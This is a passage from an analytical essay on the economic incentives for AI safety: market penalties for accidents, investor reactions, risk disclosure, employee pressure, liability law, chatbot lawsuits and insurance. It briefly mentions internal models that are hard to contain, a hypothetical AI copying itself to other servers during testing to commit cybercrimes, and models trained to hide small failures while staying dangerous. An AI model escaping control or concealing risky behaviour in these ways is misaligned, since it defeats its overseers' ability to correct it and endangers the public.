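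A lower share price matters most to a company that needs to raise money. Suppose investors value a developer at $100 billion and it wants to raise $10 billion. The new investors get about 9% of the company. If a scandal cuts the valuation to $80 billion, the same $10 billion buys about 11%, leaving a smaller share for the existing owners, who often include managers and staff.

This penalty doesn't always deter carelessness. If the public cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, an accident at one company hurts them all, and the company responsible bears only part of the loss. Harm that takes years to appear may come to light after the managers responsible have left. A fast-growing company may also earn more by hurrying than it expects to lose. Suppose an early release adds $4 billion to a company's value but brings a 10% chance of an accident that would reduce it by $20 billion.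 The expected loss is $2 billion, so the company releases early.

Economists usually measure the penalty with an event study. They work out how a share normally moves with the market, predict its return for the days around an accident, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. If a share that normally follows the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. This method measures only the effect of what investors did not already expect. Investors who expected some accidents will have paid less for the shares beforehand, so a small fall on the day does not prove that accidents cost the company little.

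### Airline crashes

Airline crashes suit this method because they are sudden and public. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, note that insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after a crash but not the loss of passengers who stay away. They compared demand after crashes with the demand they would otherwise have expected. They found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines, and only weak signs of one after deregulation. Airlines' shares fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was quite small compared with what a crash costs society.

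Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated plane crashes by cause in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989). An airline's shares fell significantly after crashes that were its fault, but not after other crashes. Investors therefore seem to penalize airlines for carelessness, which gives airlines a reason to be careful.

Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubted that the share-price penalty for accidents gives airlines a direct reason to improve safety. They too found large movements in share prices after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading in airline shares. If the price soon recovers, the fall costs the airline little unless it needs to sell shares in the meantime.

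### Car recalls

The best-known evidence for a large penalty comes from Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman's 1985 study of product recalls. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018) reports that they examined 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981 and found that companies lost an average of 2.48% of their share value over 11 trading days. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) puts the loss they found in major recalls at nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall. Rival carmakers lost value too, as one would expect if buyers partly blamed the whole industry.

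Later researchers found much smaller losses. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 29 recalls that did not overlap with others. The average loss was 0.31%, which was not statistically significant, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Marcus and Bromiley, using somewhat different data, found a fall like Jarrell and Peltzman's in the two days around a recall, but almost none of it remained after ten days. Most of the effect came from Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy in the 1970s.

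Stephan's undergraduate thesis found no average effect in 201 recalls of at least 250,000 cars between 1980 and 2016. It left out Chrysler because the company's ownership kept changing, so it could not have detected the effect that Marcus and Bromiley found at that company. By contrast, *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014 and reports that companies' share prices fell significantly when their recalls became public, while rivals' share prices briefly rose. So investors probably do punish some recalls, but Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate for cars looks too high.

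Even a real penalty deters managers only if they notice it. Marcus and Bromiley cite interviews in which Ford's financial officer recalled that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it over the Pinto's fuel tank. The shares rose after Ford announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. In an earlier study of alleged corporate crimes, over 40% of the share price reactions were positive. A manager who remembers one or two such cases could easily conclude that investors don't care.

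The penalty can also discourage honesty. University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes a study of 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013, of which 73% came in clusters. The first company in a cluster suffered a share price penalty up to 67% larger than that of the companies that followed. The researchers think carmakers delay their recalls, consciously or not, to avoid being first, and so leave dangerous cars on the road for longer. They suggest requiring carmakers to report when they first learned of a defect, as American makers of drugs and medical devices already must. An AI developer that finds a serious fault in its model has a similar reason to delay disclosing it until a rival has bad news too.

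### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

Share prices show what investors think of an accident, but not whether companies become safer. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, measured safety more directly. Around 2000, after changes to American electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety.

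Hausman compared the change in safety at the plants that were sold with the change over the same period at those that weren't, which removes improvements that all plants shared. If incidents fell from ten to six at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be two fewer incidents, not four.

Hausman reports that safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions by regulators, and lower radiation exposure among workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Other researchers had found that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, so the plants were running more and apparently still having fewer incidents. Hausman argues that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so each idle day costs its owner a lot of profit. Regulated utilities could pass their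 costs on to customers, so they had less reason to worry about a shutdown.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant if the analysis stopped before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. This weakens the claim that competition made the plants safer, but it does not support the fear that competition made them more dangerous.

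### What carries over to AI

A nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut, and a regulator can keep it shut. Hausman says that the result depends heavily on the threat of a shutdown and might not hold under weaker rules. An AI developer has a similar reason to avoid faults that force it to take a product offline. But a model that helps someone commit fraud can keep earning money, and so can one with a dangerous ability that nobody has discovered.

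Hausman also had no direct measure of the risk of a catastrophe, and assumed that plants with fewer small incidents are less likely to have a disaster. This is plausible for reactors, where a fire or a faulty pump could lead to something worse. It is harder to say whether a chatbot that makes fewer everyday mistakes is less likely to help cause a catastrophe. Because plant owners have limited liability for a catastrophic accident, Hausman considers their private incentives inadequate even where competition improves everyday safety.

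Hausman also warns that the owner of a plant that is about to close may skip repairs, because the owner has few future profits to protect. The same may apply to an AI developer that is running out of money or expects to fall hopelessly behind, since it has less of a reputation to protect than a successful one.

The airline studies may be too optimistic a guide to AI, because investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed and which company was flying it. When an AI product causes harm, the model provider and the firm that built the product may blame each other. If misleading AI-generated news slowly erodes trust in the press, no single event would trigger a fall in a company's share price.

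### How investors react to AI risks

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how AI risks affect the cost of capital. In slightly simplified form, their model gives the value of a company as

*V = (π − pL)/(r + λ)*

Here *π* is the profit the company expects in a year without accidents, *p* is the chance of an accident, and *L* is the loss it would cause. Investors would want a return of *r* even without the risk that the shares suddenly collapse, and they demand an extra return of *λ* for that risk. Poor management of social risks raises *p*, *L* and *λ*.

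Suppose a company expects to make $100 million a year and investors want a return of 8%, so it is worth $1.25 billion. A 2% yearly chance of losing $200 million in an accident lowers its expected profit by $4 million and its value to $1.2 billion. If investors also demand one more percentage point of return, the value drops to about $1.07 billion. In this example, the higher return investors demand costs the owners more than twice as much as the expected accident losses.

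Ceccarelli and Wang tested the model using the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made investors think harder about the promise and dangers of AI. They sorted American companies by ESG score, a rating of how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The scores mattered more for companies more exposed to AI, and the effect came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially data privacy and security.

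Prices in the options market suggested that investors had become more worried about a sudden collapse at companies that managed social risks badly. But analysts did not revise their profit forecasts for these low-rated companies any differently from those for high-rated ones. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for the risk, which makes capital more expensive for low-rated companies. These companies underperformed again in November 2023, after OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed Sam Altman, which drew attention to disagreements over safety.

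The later returns are harder to interpret. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a strategy of buying the worst-rated shares and betting against the best-rated ones earned about 55% between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as investors' reward for taking the risk. But that reward is very large, and investors might instead have marked the badly rated companies down too far at first. The study also excludes technology companies because it is about businesses that use AI. It therefore suggests that investors can demand higher returns for AI risks, but not that they do so for the companies that build the models.

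Event studies of AI incidents are still rare. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average short-term loss of about 21% at five American firms. That is more than eight times Jarrell and Peltzman's figure for car recalls, but with only five firms, one or two unusual cases could account for it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk. The disclosure may have lowered the price earlier, or it may just have made the incident less surprising.

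### Which harms companies tell investors about

Public companies in the United States must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues examined which harms these warnings cover. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm. For 1,901 of them, they could check filings made before and after the incident by a company responsible for it.

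For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media.

Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of risk that Alphabet's filings already mentioned. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention this kind of risk before or after the incident.

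Some gap could arise by chance, because companies disclose certain risks much more often than others. To check, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance about 29% of the harms to society, but they actually warned about 1%.

This fits the view that investors care about harm when it costs the company money. A person whose data leaks can complain or sue, but nobody can claim compensation for a less trustworthy internet. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. Some companies may have left out risks that investors would have wanted to know about.

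The pressure is also weaker on very large companies. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, even though many of these incidents involved injuries to their workers or failures that affected their users. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company. If they are right, investors are least likely to react to a single mistake by some of the companies whose AI reaches the most people.

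Disclosure has improved since ChatGPT's release. The share of incidents whose risk companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies hardly ever say that a risk has become real. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and after only about 1% did they update a warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. Some 96% of harms to society since the start of 2024 still went undisclosed.

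Better disclosure might make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. However, injury records are numbers that investors can compare across mines, whereas most warnings about AI are general.

The study excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not registered with the American securities regulator. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Once a developer sells shares to the public, it has to describe its material risks and may be liable for misleading statements. Investors will then learn more about dangers to the company, but not necessarily about dangers to everyone else.

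### xAI's fundraising during a scandal

In early January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. On 6 January, when the scandal was already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than its $15 billion target. Six days later the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where Grok was posting the images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

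The scandal did not stop investors from putting in more money than xAI had asked for. But they had probably agreed on most of the terms before it broke, so what they would have paid a month later cannot be inferred from the sum. It cannot be inferred from SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February either, because Elon Musk controlled both companies and no outside buyer set the price.

Most of the victims had no commercial relationship with xAI. To an investor who cared only about money, the images mattered if they led to fines, bans or lost advertising. Those costs might have looked small beside the possible profits of a leading AI company, so growth could have outweighed the bad reputation.

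### Anthropic's reputation for safety

Anthropic has more to lose from an accusation of carelessness, because its reputation for caution helps it win customers and recruits. On 18 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, critics published a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own.

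The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Such a statement can hurt Anthropic only if investors, customers or potential recruits act on it, and it is too soon to tell whether they will.

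If the statement does hurt Anthropic, rivals may decide to keep their safety promises to avoid similar harm, or not to make any, since a company that never claimed to be careful cannot disappoint people in this way. Investors would encourage rivals to keep their promises only if they also lowered their valuations of companies that make none.

### Pressure from staff

Employees know things about a model that buyers and investors don't, often before its release. Skilled researchers are also hard to replace and can easily find work at a rival. They are therefore better placed than almost anyone else to penalize a developer for neglecting safety.

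Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. If either company does so, staff concerns may be part of the reason, but so may the test results that raised them.

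Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the subject surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

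Researchers may do more for safety by threatening to leave than by leaving. Suppose ten researchers say they will go unless their company spends another $20 million on testing, and replacing each of them would cost $3 million. Giving in is cheaper for the company. Once they have left, it has already lost the $30 million, and more testing will not bring them back. The company then has a reason to spend more only if it expects others to follow, or if the departures make recruitment harder.

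Departures also change who is left to argue. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), observed that the people who care most about an organization's quality may be the first to leave, so it loses its most determined critics. If 40 of a company's 100 researchers want it to slow down, and 20 of them leave and the company hires 20 people who don't, support falls from 40% to 20%, and the company may find it easier to race.

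Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading developers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed and speaks publicly about the danger. In September he put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. A company may take such a warning more seriously from someone who runs part of its research than from a former employee. But it can also cite that person's presence as evidence that it is responsible, whether or not it acts on the advice.

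Employees who own shares in their company lose some of their own wealth if a public warning lowers the price, and those who believe the company will win the AI race expect to lose the most by selling early. The people who do resign may therefore be unusually worried, unusually well off or less hopeful about the company, so their views may not reflect those of their former colleagues.

The effect of departures also depends on where people go. When a safety researcher moves to a rival, the rival may gain the skills the first developer loses, with little change in the industry as a whole. Askell's move to Anthropic may have had this effect. Brundage's auditing institute, by contrast, could put pressure on every developer, including those whose own staff never complain.

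## Liability and insurance

Investors and staff can penalize a company for harming strangers only if they hear about the harm and care about it. A court can order the company to pay damages regardless.

Liability therefore turns harm to others into a cost for the developer. The company in the earlier example turns down a $10 million measure that would cut the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points, because $80 million of the harm would fall on other people. If the company had to compensate them in full, it would buy the measure, because the $16 million saved in expected damages would exceed what the measure costs.

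### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. For example, if a safety measure costs $10 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm, a company that skips it is negligent and has to pay for any accident.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and another whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour owes compensation in both cases because American law treats blasting and keeping tigers as "abnormally dangerous". Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the most advanced AI systems similarly.

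If courts made no mistakes, both negligence and strict liability would lead the company to buy the safety measure. The rules differ in who bears the remaining risk. Suppose the measure cuts the chance of an accident from 30% to 10%, which leaves $8 million of expected harm to strangers. Under negligence, a careful company pays for none of this harm, so it will launch a product that earns it $5 million. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm, so it would expect to lose money and would cancel the launch.

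Negligence also requires the victim to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this is likely to be very hard with AI systems, because even the developers cannot always say why a system fails. Under current American law, the victim also cannot argue that the company should not have built or released the system at all.

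Product liability lies between strict liability and negligence. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) point out in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that people often call it strict, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective. The defect can be a faulty design, a flaw in one unit, or inadequate warnings. Most users of an AI model get the same one, so claims against developers are mainly about design and warnings.

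### Harm that courts cannot charge for

Courts rarely make companies pay for all the harm they cause. The company in the example will buy the safety measure only if it expects to pay third parties at least $30 million after an accident. If only a quarter of the victims can prove their case, it expects to pay $20 million and does not buy the measure.

Damages are hard to recover when harm is spread thinly over many people. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million people $20 each, the total is $20 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $20. Victims can sometimes sue together, though this is harder if each had a different conversation with the chatbot. Delay also weakens the incentive to invest in safety. To a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, paying $100 million in ten years is like paying about $39 million now.

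Liability also gives a company too little incentive to prevent disasters so large that it would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion could cause a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, and that spending $2 billion on safety would halve the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. The spending would reduce expected harm to society by $5 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so the spending would reduce its own expected loss by only $0.25 billion, and the firm declines.

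Higher damages would not change the firm's decision, because it could not pay them. Liability would make the measure worthwhile only for a firm worth at least $400 billion. A reader of Weil's summary objected that the prospect of bankruptcy would deter even a company like Facebook. Bankruptcy is a severe penalty, but a firm that considers only money would weigh that loss by its 1% chance of happening.

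*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses an argument by the economist Randolph Beard that limited assets can also encourage some spending on care, because a firm can no longer lose in court the money it has already spent on safety. This effect hardly matters for rare disasters. In the example, it is worth $10 million, or 0.5% of the $2 billion.

The problem is worse for some developers than for others. Alphabet, worth trillions of dollars, has far more to lose than a start-up. If a start-up worth $50 billion and a firm worth $1 trillion each ran a 1% risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the start-up would expect to lose $0.5 billion and the larger firm $10 billion. Liability would therefore put the richer firm at a disadvantage against an equally dangerous rival. In the worst disasters, as Weil says, there might be no courts left to hear the case.

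### Does liability make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that product liability adds much safety for widely sold products such as cars and drugs. They argue that liability should be credited only with the improvement beyond what market forces and regulation already achieve. Popular products attract the attention of journalists, customers and regulators, so there may be little left for lawsuits to improve. The lawsuits are also expensive, with the two sides spending an average of more than a dollar on legal expenses for each dollar that reaches a victim.

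Several studies examined a period when American product liability grew rapidly. Makers of small aircraft spent about nine times as much on claims and legal defence in the mid-1980s as they had a decade earlier, but fatal accidents did not fall any faster. A later study found that strict liability made flying more dangerous, because it depressed sales of new planes and people kept flying old ones. John Graham studied car deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found no detectable effect of liability.

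Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this is far too little evidence for abolishing a whole body of law. The few studies relied on crude data and could easily have missed a real effect. They also consider planes a poor guide to other products, since much of what makes a plane fly also keeps it from crashing. In interviews published in 1983, executives of large firms said product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear idea of what to change.

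The two sides disagree about Graham's research, which also examined particular safety problems such as the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Polinsky and Shavell emphasize his finding that carmakers responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputation, while Goldberg and Zipursky emphasize that he found liability contributed to most of the improvements and sometimes sped them up. Both describe his findings fairly, which suggests that how much liability achieves on its own may be the wrong question.

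Goldberg and Zipursky argue that lawsuits can uncover facts that journalists report and regulators then act on, so markets and regulation might work less well without lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell mention this effect but give it less weight. Customers can also take years to learn about a danger. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies only partly to AI. Chatbots are among the most widely used products in the world, and their failures are well publicized. But the market forces and regulation that might make liability unnecessary are weaker for AI than for cars or drugs, for the reasons Askell and colleagues gave.

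There is less disagreement about harm to strangers, because Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers have little reason to punish a company for it. They note that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Revenue also depends on the price of oil, so the figures are only an illustration, but drivers evidently did not stop buying from Exxon in large numbers.

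Liability could also discourage useful inventions. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that courts find new products harder to assess than familiar ones. If courts are biased against unfamiliar risks, companies may hold back a new product that is safer than the one it would replace. Courts might show this bias against an AI system that makes fewer but stranger mistakes than a human doctor.

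### Damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay punitive damages for the disaster it had risked, on top of compensation for the victim.

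In the example of the $50 billion firm, the expected harm from the disaster is $10 billion, of which the firm would bear $0.5 billion and could ignore the other $9.5 billion. Suppose the same weakness in its AI system has a 25% chance of causing a near miss, which would cost the firm $38 billion in punitive damages. The expected damages are then $9.5 billion, so the firm takes the whole risk into account. If it buys the $2 billion safety measure, the harm it can ignore falls to $4.75 billion and the court halves the damages to match. The measure then saves the firm $5 billion, the same amount it saves society, and the firm buys it because the saving exceeds the price.

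This works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were 10%, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which the firm could not pay. Weil accepts that his approach does little about disasters that come without warning, or that developers expect to come without warning, and he is not sure any politically realistic policy would do much about them.

Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. A developer could train its model not to commit small, visible frauds while leaving it just as likely to do something catastrophic. Weil calls this a real danger and would allow the extra damages only if the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely. The more closely the two were connected, the larger the damages would be. A court would need expert evidence to judge that connection, and the experts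 would probably disagree about how likely a disaster is when it has never happened.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $1 billion of harm, the award in the example would be 38 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts could make the necessary changes but legislation is more likely to succeed. Developers could also learn about the penalty in advance from a law, without waiting for a case to reach court.

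Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for liability, as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. One advantage of liability is that regulators don't need to know which precautions work. But someone still has to estimate the risk, and under Weil's proposal much of that work would fall to judges, juries and insurers.

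### The chatbot lawsuits

Most of the prominent American cases concern harm to users, often teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling made it easier for other families to sue, but did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

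*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the court had dismissed the suit after the two sides agreed to settle, so no court will decide liability in this case. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. A settlement costs the company money, so it can still encourage caution. But if the amount stays secret, other developers cannot tell how much a similar failure would cost them.

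Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed suicide methods with him. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to launch it before a competing Google product. If a court confirmed this, it would be unusually direct evidence that competition harmed safety. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help.

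In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raine case with others in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve cases at the time, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI had to make less flattering in 2025. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

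Other suits concern harm to people who were not using the chatbot. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. In Florida, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this defence, developers will have little financial reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

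On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states say it rushed releases with too little testing and broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

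These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the incidents may date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is safer. The watchdog Common Sense Media said in October that some of the teenage version's protections do not work as intended.

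The states are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, which gives them some advantages over the families. They can act for many people at once, including those whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. They can also show that OpenAI misled the public without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But a company can avoid penalties for misleading claims either by making its product safer or by promising less.

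Such suits can be expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on teenagers. Fortune reports that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures, and that OpenAI is making a similar appeal. A company that has to pay for safety measures has reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. In the game from the 2019 paper, having rivals pay would reduce the disadvantage of being careful alone.

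The lawsuits may already have changed some products. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of the Raine suit, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. Both companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press, so it is impossible to say how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes. But as Goldberg and Zipursky would point out, the politicians and the press were themselves reacting largely to the lawsuits.

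### New liability laws

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over AI. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

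These rules address the problem of proof, but only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. Companies can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a lot for AI models, which often fail in ways nobody expected.

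A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue under national rules that require proof of fault by having courts presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness had caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of a biased hiring system, for example, still depend mostly on the laws of their own country.

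The US Congress has considered one bill that would expand AI developers' liability and another that would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make when using the developers' AI. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail.

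The RISE Act would give professionals better information and more responsibility for checking the AI's answers. That makes sense for errors a doctor can catch, but it would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent mistakes the doctor would miss. California has ruled out another way to avoid liability. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

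### How insurers could price safety

Insurers lose money when their customers have accidents, so they have a reason to make those customers safer, even though insurance seems likely to make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this second effect moral hazard.

Suppose an insured developer could spend $2 million on better testing that would reduce expected claims by $3 million. If the insurer can check the testing, it can offer a discount of up to $3 million on the premium, and the developer saves money if the discount exceeds $2 million. If the insurer cannot check, it has no reason to offer a discount, and the developer has less reason to do the testing than an uninsured one. Insurers can also refuse cover, require certain precautions, or make the customer pay the first part of any loss.

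*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance grows, though it did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurers have a mixed record. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have charged too little to win business, or have encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability.

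Trout's review of research on competition and liability suggests that insurers have less to contribute when the victims are customers. In the simplest models, buyers understand the risks and competition has no particular effect on safety. In more realistic models, liability usually helps if buyers cannot see how safe a product is, as in Shavell's model. If companies can prove their safety to buyers, for example through outside certification, more liability can do good or harm.

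As in Tsoy's model of providers and downstream firms, having more competitors can reduce each company's safety spending, while very similar products can increase it, sometimes too much. Where companies already overspend, stricter liability would make the overspending worse. Concern for reputation can partly make up for missing information, but it weakens as the number of companies grows.

Trout sees more potential for insurers in catastrophes that strike people outside the market, because customers do little to prevent those. For example, an AI model might copy itself to other servers during testing and commit several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Insurers could also pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund. American car insurers jointly support an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people. An insurer that covered all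 the leading AI developers would benefit from research that made any of them safer, so it would have less of a free-rider problem than the developers do.

A judgment-proof firm has no reason to buy insurance against damages it could never pay, so the law would have to require it. Suppose the $50 billion firm had to carry $350 billion of disaster insurance. The $2 billion safety measure would cut the insurer's expected payout by $1.75 billion. If the insurer passed this on as a lower premium, the firm would save that amount plus the $0.25 billion reduction in its own expected loss. With $2 billion saved in total, the firm would just break even on the measure.

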